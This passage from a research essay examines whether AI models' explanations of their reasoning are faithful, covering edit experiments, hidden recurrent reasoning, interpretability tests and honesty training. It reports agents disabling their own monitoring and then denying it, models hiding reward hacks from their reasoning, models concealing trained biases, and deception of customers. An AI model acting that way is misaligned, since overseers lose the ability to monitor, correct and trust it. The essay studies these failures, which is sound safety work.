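A larger problem is that a model may treat edited reasoning differently from its own. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Schrödinger's CoT* by having gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model writes that 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a digit, such as changing 511 to 611 in the second sum, and checked whether the model then wrote 641. The model wrote the result that followed from the altered number only 39.3% of the time, on average across the steps tested. Even when it just had to copy the final total, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

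This suggests that the model often didn't need the steps, though it might use a step in ordinary runs and stop relying on it only when the number looks wrong. To test this, the researchers controlled the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to what the model computes next. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unedited problems and made the model use those patterns on the edited ones. For the second sum, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. When they imposed patterns from other *edited* problems, the figure was 14.7%, so fixing the attention does not by itself make the model follow the number.

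The second sum thus resembles the note in the note-first model. The model normally uses it, but changing it activates a backup, so the answer stays the same and the but-for test misses the cause. Halpern's definition requires changing one factor while keeping the backup from taking over. Imposing the usual attention pattern is close to this, but not identical, because the patterns came from other problems.

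The researchers also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A model processes each token through a series of layers, and the researchers inserted the activations for the altered number at different layers. The model mostly followed the altered number when they inserted them in layers 5 to 19. They interpret this to mean that the early layers check for inconsistencies, so an error inserted later escapes the check, while one inserted very late comes too late to affect the result.

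In one run, the researchers edited the model's reasoning so that it added 500 to 252 instead of adding 100, then let it continue freely. The model subtracted 325 and arrived at 427, the correct sum of 252 and 175. It could hardly have chosen 325 without already having the answer in some form. In 60 hand-labelled runs, the model openly corrected the error in 73.3%, followed it to a wrong answer in 3.3%, and reached the correct answer in 23.3% by a detour like this one or by disregarding its own working.

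*Thought Branches* (2025) gives further evidence that editing a model's reasoning can make the reasoning seem less influential than it is. In scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, handwritten changes to its reasoning had almost no effect on how often it did so. Replacing a passage with a different version generated by the model itself had much larger effects, and for some passages the behaviour disappeared. Handwritten sentences often didn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon overrode them.

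However, models are not good at *reporting* such edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that models detected changes with only very modest accuracy, and did about as well with other models' reasoning as with their own. This is compatible with the results on addition, because a wrong sum is unusually easy to detect, and a model's attention can shift away from a number without the model being able to report that anyone changed it.

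Edits can also make reasoning look more important than it is. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) altered only the last step, which stated the answer, in some commonsense reasoning, and a small model's accuracy fell from 82% to 29%. A model that copies the last answer it sees will seem to depend on its reasoning even if it ignores the argument. The flawed texts in *RFEval* also argue for a particular answer, so some of the causal influence it detects could come from copying.

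An intervention can affect a model's reasoning even when the final answer stays the same. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models often recover from random text inserted into their reasoning, but the reasoning often becomes more than 50% longer.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

All these tests depend on the model writing its reasoning down. On 1 September 2026, Amir Efrati, Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew reported in The Information that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. Kahn (2026) explains the technique in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, an article for Fortune. An ordinary language model sends each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth sends it through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between,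 so some of the reasoning never becomes text.

OpenAI researchers replied that the report had caused undue alarm and that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to the post, this is reassuring because running 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. The main concern it raises is that OpenAI or its competitors could later increase the number of loops.

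Depth limits what a model can work out without writing. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* explains that in an ordinary model, a result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through a token the model writes. A calculation with too many steps for one pass therefore has to go through the text. This fits METR's finding that models almost always showed their working when a clue required calculation. With more loops, fewer problems would require writing. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes designs in which the text could even be filler, because later tokens can use stored results from the deeper passes over earlier ones.

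Written reasoning is also becoming less informative for other reasons. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that models have become much smarter even when they do not reason in words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

If researchers edited such a model's written reasoning and the answer changed, they could still conclude that the text mattered. But they would learn less about how the model reached its answer, because more of the process would happen outside the text. In principle, the same test works on hidden steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaced one hidden step at a time and let the rest of the computation continue. That requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders do not have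 for Astra.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers also need to look at activations when an explanation comes after the answer. The best-known example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition of 36 and 59, mentioned earlier. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found two parallel processes. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95. But Claude's explanation described the method taught in schools, in which you add the ones and carry the 1.

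This explanation describes a different calculation from the one the researchers found, though it is a correct way to add 36 and 59 and would convince most people. A likely reason is that Claude learned to *explain* addition from people's descriptions of it but developed its own way of *doing* addition in training. If so, the explanation has no special connection to the calculation, and Claude would have given the same one however it had worked out the sum.

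*Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general way to make such comparisons. Suppose a model answers "Sweden" to a question about the director of the film *Persona* and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed it. The method translates the model's activations into words or concepts and checks whether Bergman appears among them. If he does, that supports the explanation. But a model can represent Bergman without using that information to answer, so a stronger test would be to change the representation and see whether the answer changes.

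### When an internal state plays the role of a reason

Atticus Geiger and others developed causal abstraction, a framework for tests of this kind. Researchers start with a simple causal model of how the language model might produce the answer, such as the school method, which has a variable for the carried one. They then propose that a particular internal state of the language model corresponds to that variable. To check, they run the language model on two inputs, copy the state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts. This procedure is called an interchange intervention, and Kang and colleagues used it on written steps.

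Suppose we copy a state from a run on 12 + 21, where there is nothing to carry and the answer is 33, into a run on 36 + 59. The prediction depends on what the state represents:

| What the copied state represents | Predicted answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Whether to carry a one | 85 |
| The rough size of the sum | 35 |
| The last digit of the sum | 93 |

Without the carried one, the school method gives 5 for the last digit and 3 + 5 = 8 for the tens. If we replace only the estimate, the answer should be near 33 and end in 5, and if we replace only the last digit, it should be near 95 and end in 3. Claude's explanation would be right about the carrying if some state produced the answers in the first row for many different pairs of sums. If Lindsey and colleagues are right, researchers should instead find states that produce the answers in the other two rows.

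The same standard applies to the erythropoietin case. If the model chose the liver because it is the main source before birth, some internal state should represent which organ is the main source before birth. Replacing that state with the corresponding one from a run about the spleen should make the model more likely to choose the spleen. This is the invented-animal experiment applied to a fact the model learned in training.

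The main objection is that if researchers can match a model's states to an explanation's variables in any way they like, almost any explanation will pass the test. For example, when Claude is adding 36 and 59, a program could read both numbers from its activations and calculate whether there is a one to carry. To "remove the carry", the program would replace 36 with 26. Claude would then add 26 and 59 and answer 85, as the school method predicts, but it would give that answer whatever method it used to add.

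Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple matches, for example by requiring that one direction in the activations (a fixed weighted sum of them) represent the variable. But a model might store the variable in a more complicated way that this rule could miss, and loosening the rule can lead researchers to find states that aren't there. Makelov and colleagues showed that even patching a single direction can mislead, because it can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Researchers therefore need to compare a successful intervention with one that should fail.

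### An expert's opinion inside four small models

Eftekharizadeh (2026) makes such comparisons in *What Would Falsify It?*, using a cue much like the expert's note. He gave models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. The sentence raised the rate at which the models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and by about 30 in Llama-3.2-1B. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, they credited the expert in their explanations in at most 1.8% of cases for three of the models, and in 6.4% for Qwen3-8B.

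When an explanation doesn't mention the cue, the model may have written it without drawing on the cue, or the cue may have shaped it anyway. To tell these apart, Eftekharizadeh changed which wrong option the expert had named but kept the answer the same, so that the cue could not affect the explanation merely by changing the answer. He then measured how the next-word probabilities shifted after the prompt "Why did you choose (X)? Because". He looked for three kinds of evidence that the explanation drew on the cue, each with a control from which he had removed the cue's identity.

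The first was whether a few of the model's components accounted for most of the cue's effect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top components accounted for 1.85 times as much of the effect on the explanation as random components of the same kind, below the factor of 2 he had set in advance. The effect was also too small compared with its variation.

He then copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the explanation by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a *different* option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option the expert had named, so the shift is little evidence of a connection.

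The third kind of evidence seemed the strongest. In each model, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the activations from which he could recover almost perfectly which option the expert had named. He edited the activations along these directions, either erasing the information or replacing it with what the model would have had if the expert had named another option. As a control, he repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, so that the direction carried no information about the cue. He also tried random directions with similar statistical properties. The table gives the effects as a percentage of the shift that changing the cue in the prompt would produce.

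| Model | Edit | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Either | None detected | Failed |
| Qwen3-8B | Replace | 0.01% | Failed, and the effect was negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Erase | 0.28% | Failed, because the scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Replace | 0.05% | Passed, but with unequal edits |

The Llama-3.2-3B result shows why the choice of control matters. The effect was clearly larger than that of random directions, so a researcher who had used only random directions as a control would have reported a positive result.

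Eftekharizadeh reports that Llama-3.2-1B passed under the rules he had set beforehand. But the edits along the cue's direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones, so they may have had more effect because they were bigger. For all four models, changing the option the expert names also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining, so even a clean result would not show which of these changes mattered.

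### Why a failed control does not show that there is no connection

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a connection between the cue and the explanations in the first three models is "not established", not that there is none. Each failed control concerns one intervention, made at one place and measured in one way. The cue's influence might be spread across several directions, stored in a form that a single direction cannot capture, or carried by components he did not test. The experiment on copied activations also does not rule out a real effect of up to about 2% of the natural one, positive or negative.

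Edits like these may also have small effects even if the explanation does draw on the cue. The addition experiments showed that a model can fall back on another source when researchers disturb the one it normally uses. Eftekharizadeh edited the activations at a single position near the end of the question but left the sentence about the expert in the prompt, so the model could still get the cue by rereading that sentence while writing its explanation.

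If a model explains its answer by rereading the prompt, the explanation is connected to the cue but not to the process that produced the answer. Suppose the model in the erythropoietin case says that it followed the expert. It may have reread the note and judged that such notes are usually persuasive. The explanation would then be true, but it would not be evidence of privileged access, because anyone who read the prompt could have given it.

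It also wouldn't be enough to show that the state that produced the answer affected the explanation. It might affect only the tone, for example by making the model sound more confident about the liver. That would be the wrong kind of causal connection, like the one between the climber's thoughts and his loosened grip. The model is reporting the note's influence only if that influence leads it to mention the note.

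## What makes a self-explanation honest?

Suppose the user in the erythropoietin case asks the model whether the expert's note affected its answer. The model says no, and that it based its answer on the medical facts. If the note did change the answer, the reply is false, but it may still be honest. In Davidson's example, the person who poisons Charles is sincere but wrong about his own motive. To call the model's reply dishonest, we need to know what information the model had when it wrote the reply.

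### A mistake, a lie and a misleading truth

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy by comparing what a model believes with the facts, and honesty by comparing what it states with what it believes. A model that believes the capital of France is Lyon, and says so, is inaccurate but honest. The paper defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true.

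For a self-explanation, the relevant belief is about what caused the model's answer. The model makes a *mistake* if it has no usable information that the note changed its answer, and it answers "no" because a careful answerer usually would. It tells a *lie* if it represents the note's influence and answers "no" so that the user will believe otherwise. It tells a *misleading truth* if it represents the note's influence but lists three facts about the liver so that the user will conclude that the note played no part. The finance minister did this when she spoke only about child obesity.

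The definition of lying does not cover the misleading truth, because the model believes everything it says. A definition of deception does. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), an earlier paper by Ward and other co-authors, says in effect that S deceives T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T to believe φ,
2. φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

The paper defines intention much as Ward's later work does. It defines belief by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. Here φ is "the note made no difference". The definition of deception does not require S to say anything false, so S can deceive by listing facts.

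Deception also does not require S to believe that φ is false. If a model has no view about why it acted but says "no" to reassure the user, it is *bluffing*. A bluff is deception but not a lie, much as a car dealer deceives a buyer by saying the brakes work when he has never checked them.

| Reply about the note | Is it false? | Does the model represent the note's influence? | Lie? | Deception, if the user believes it? |
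|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bluff | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The table omits one case. A model might represent the note's influence somewhere in its activations but still give a false explanation, because the process that writes the explanation never uses that information. This would be more like failing to recall a name than lying.

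### Does the model know what moved it?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. If that is right, a model can be mistaken or bluff about its reasons, but it can't lie about them.

Eftekharizadeh could recover from four models' activations which option the expert had named in the note. Anyone who reads the note knows that, so the result doesn't show whether the models represented that the note *changed their answers*.

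*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can contain information that it doesn't disclose. The study used an open copy, based on Llama-3.3-70B, of a model that Anthropic had designed to test auditors. The model had learned to exploit invented biases in its reward system, such as higher scores for answers that mention a country's population. It had then been trained never to disclose this. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could switch on and off. After the model wrote a response with the adapter off, they switched the adapter on and asked for an honest review, ending in a pass or a fail. The adapter's training examples covered problems such as flattery and made-up statistics, but none contained the invented biases.

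| Reviewer | Biased responses it caught | Clean responses it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama was given the same responses, so it could detect only what was visible in the text. With the adapter, the model's answers often named the specific bias, for example that its reward model rewarded population figures even when they were irrelevant. The model already had this information but denied it when asked.

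That is close to a lie, but it is unclear whether the model means to mislead anyone, or whether it knows what caused the particular response. Its training had rewarded denials, so it may deny hacking by reflex. It may also have learned that its reward system favors population figures, seen one in the response, and inferred why it was there. A version that kept the adapter off until the response was finished, so that it read exactly the activations the response had produced, was less accurate overall, at 84.8% or 87.3% depending on the training data, compared with 96.0%. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once.

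A detailed confession can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained student models on the outputs of teachers, 14 of which had a planted quirk, and then asked the students about their goals. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. One student with a harmless teacher also confessed to specific goals about increasing engagement and collecting data. Nobody had planted these goals, and they mostly followed from the question.

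### Does the reply depend on what the model stands to gain?

Researchers also need evidence about the model's aims to tell a mistake from a lie or a bluff. They could tell the model in some runs that the user welcomes answers based on expert opinion, and in others that she will mark such answers down. Suppose the note raises the share of B answers to 85% in both conditions, but the model credits the note in 60% of its replies when such answers are welcome and only 5% when they are marked down. Since the note has the same effect on the answers in both conditions, something about the incentive must explain the difference in what the model reports.

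Researchers would need to include cases where the note made no difference. If a model credits the note in 60% of those replies too, it is just telling the user what they like to hear, and may be unable to detect what influenced its reply. If it credits the note mainly where the note mattered, and stops when admitting this would have bad consequences, it can probably detect the note's influence and is concealing it. The same comparison works for explanations that are true but misleading, provided the researchers check which facts the model selects as well as whether they are true.

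Without experiments, it is hard to tell whether an agent's false statement about its own behaviour is a lie, as a recent incident shows. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the monitoring of its own behaviour and then falsely told the user that it had not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company does not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for its agents' behaviour. The denial was about what the agent had done, which should be easier to report than why, because an agent can normally reread a record of its actions. The denial may have been a mistake or a bluff if the agent no longer had that record in front of it, and a misreading or a lie if it did. Giving the same agent the same record many times, with and without a reason to hide its actions, and checking when it denies them would help distinguish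 these possibilities.

### Rewarding the right mention

Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so training for honest explanation has to reward something they can check. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward agreement between influence and mention. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late. If the model now says that Jordan wanted to take credit, its explanation earns the reward only if it mentions the word. If the answer stays the same, it earns the reward only if it leaves the word out:

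r = 1 if (the insertion changed the answer) = (the explanation mentions the insertion), and 0 otherwise.

Cheah and colleagues balanced their examples so that the insertion changed the answer in exactly half of them, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion gets the reward only half the time. They scored the results by the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it, which is zero for both strategies.

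Researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on single inserted words or on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The correlations were near zero before training. Afterwards, with inserted words, they were 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen, and with hints they were 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. If a model mentions the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.664 means that it correctly chooses whether to mention it in about 83% of cases. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but barely from one kind of insertion to the other, except that Llama reached 0.178 on hints after training only on inserted words.

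In a separate experiment, the models were trained only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. They learned this, but when asked to explain an answer, they often still wrote that the inserted word had not affected it. So being able to detect an influence was not enough to make them disclose it. The paper reports the same two scores for hints in this experiment as in the main one, so one pair may be a copying error.

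The researchers measured influence on the original model and did not repeat the measurements as training changed it, so some of the improvement may come from the models' answers changing to fit the old labels. Their program detected mentions by searching for forms of the inserted word, so it could miss a paraphrase. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, particularly when they mentioned no influence. This lowers the risk of a wrong mention but gives the reader less information.

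Because this reward is for accuracy, a model could earn it without detecting anything about its own case, by learning which sorts of hint usually change answers, the way Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. The reward also uses a but-for test. If the prompt already contains the user's remark, adding the note does not change the note-first model's answer, so training would teach that model not to mention the note it followed.

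*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report internal signals, such as how active one of their neurons is. A model may learn to guess such a signal from other clues, so the researchers changed the signals directly during training to tie the reports more closely to them. This made reports of naturally occurring signals more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. The skill carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers outside the training. Even an accurate report of a neuron's activity does not tell a user why the model chose B. CHIVE's results suggest that explaining the choice is hard, since its models learned to predict the effects of edits better than they learned to volunteer causes.

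### Rewarding the confession separately

A model rewarded for high scores has an incentive to hide how it got them. Dietz and colleagues describe a 2025 attempt by Joglekar and others at OpenAI to remove this incentive. The model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession, and the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well it did the task. A model that cheats on a coding test and admits it therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and also gains the reward for honesty. The models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

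That result concerns failures to confess, but the false confession described above shows why confessions to things that never happened should also be counted. The grader must also be able to recognise an honest confession, or training will reward confessions that merely sound honest. In a confession, the model reports whether it broke a rule, not why it gave an answer. Following an expert breaks no rule, so the model in the erythropoietin case could confess fully without mentioning the note.

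Dietz and colleagues also point out that this method trains the same weights that do the task, so it could make the model worse at the task. Their adapter avoids this because it is off while the model does the task. But they had to train the adapter on reviews by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to judge what the first model had been aware of. If Claude judged wrongly, the adapter learned to report things the first model did not know.

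Rewarding honest conduct in general may have a smaller effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents whose incentives favoured misleading customers, for example about refunds. Training aimed at honesty lowered one model's deception rate from 21% to 17–18%. For one of the training methods, the margin of error ranged from a 20-point fall to a 12-point rise, so that method may not have reduced deception.

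### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

Training can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less open. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

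If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model didn't mention about 11 of those 100, compared with about 46 of the 126, so the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

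In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The penalty made reasoning that mentioned a hack less likely, which is enough to explain the change without assuming that the model intended to hide anything. But the same process could also produce a model that deliberately conceals its reasons, and its reasoning might look no different. It is unknown whether training for faithful explanations would work in such a model, and *Introspective Coupling* (2026), another study of this kind of training, leaves the question open.

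### Reasons as commitments

This section has so far treated a self-explanation as a report about the past, which is accurate or inaccurate when the model gives it. Some philosophers think that giving a reason is also a commitment. Victoria McGeer argues that when people say what they believe or want, they take on a responsibility to act accordingly, and that this is part of why others can rely on what they say. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters applies this idea to explanations of decisions. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with none, her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than simply conclude that experience sometimes matters to her and sometimes doesn't. Because she knows this, she has a motive to follow the reason she gave.

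Peters finds support in later choice-blindness studies. People who had explained why they "chose" a face they had actually rejected tended to pick that face when asked to choose again. In another study, people received false feedback about their political opinions, and many defended the opinions they were told they held. The resulting change in their opinions could last a week, especially among those who had given reasons. A reason someone invents can therefore become a real reason for what they later choose or believe.

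Peters argues that AI systems, unlike people, can't make a wrong explanation true by changing how they decide. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, and a second program wrongly explains its predictions by age. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer fixes it, because the second program can't influence the first. A person who wrongly gave age as her reason could make it true by starting to decide by age.

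This argument fits systems in which one program decides and another explains. It fits a chatbot less well, because the chatbot generates its next answer from text that includes its earlier explanation. If a chatbot writes "I go by the medical facts, not by who endorses an answer", that sentence can affect how it uses the next expert's note. The manager still has her reputation the next day, but the chatbot's sentence doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the model has saved it or someone has trained the model on it.

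Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons work as commitments by asking it to explain an answer, then giving it new questions with misleading notes from experts. Suppose it follows 85% of these notes without having been asked for an explanation, but only 30% after saying that it goes by the facts. The researchers would then show it the same statement, presented as another model's explanation. If it again follows about 30% of the notes, the statement works like an instruction, whoever wrote it. If it follows about 85%, the model gives special weight to its own words. The researchers should also try explanations that commit the model to something worse, such as "I always trust experts", because a model that is simply being careful would resist those. They could repeat everything in new conversations to see how long the effect lasts.

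Behaving consistently with a report afterwards does not make the original report true. If the note led the model to choose the liver, then "I went by the facts" was false when the model said it, even if the model ignores every later note. Peters accepts that people cannot change what caused their past decisions, but he claims that their explanations become better guides to what they will do next.

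He also argues that people must usually be right about their reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But others have to notice an inconsistency before they can point it out. Only the experimenters were comparing the positions of the stockings, so nobody else would have caught the shoppers who chose the ones on the right.

Commitments also create a problem for prediction tests. If a model gives a false explanation and then acts on it, a test later in the same conversation will seem to confirm the explanation. To check the original report, researchers need to ask related questions in a separate conversation that does not contain the explanation. They need to keep the explanation in the conversation if they are testing whether the model goes on to act as it said it would.
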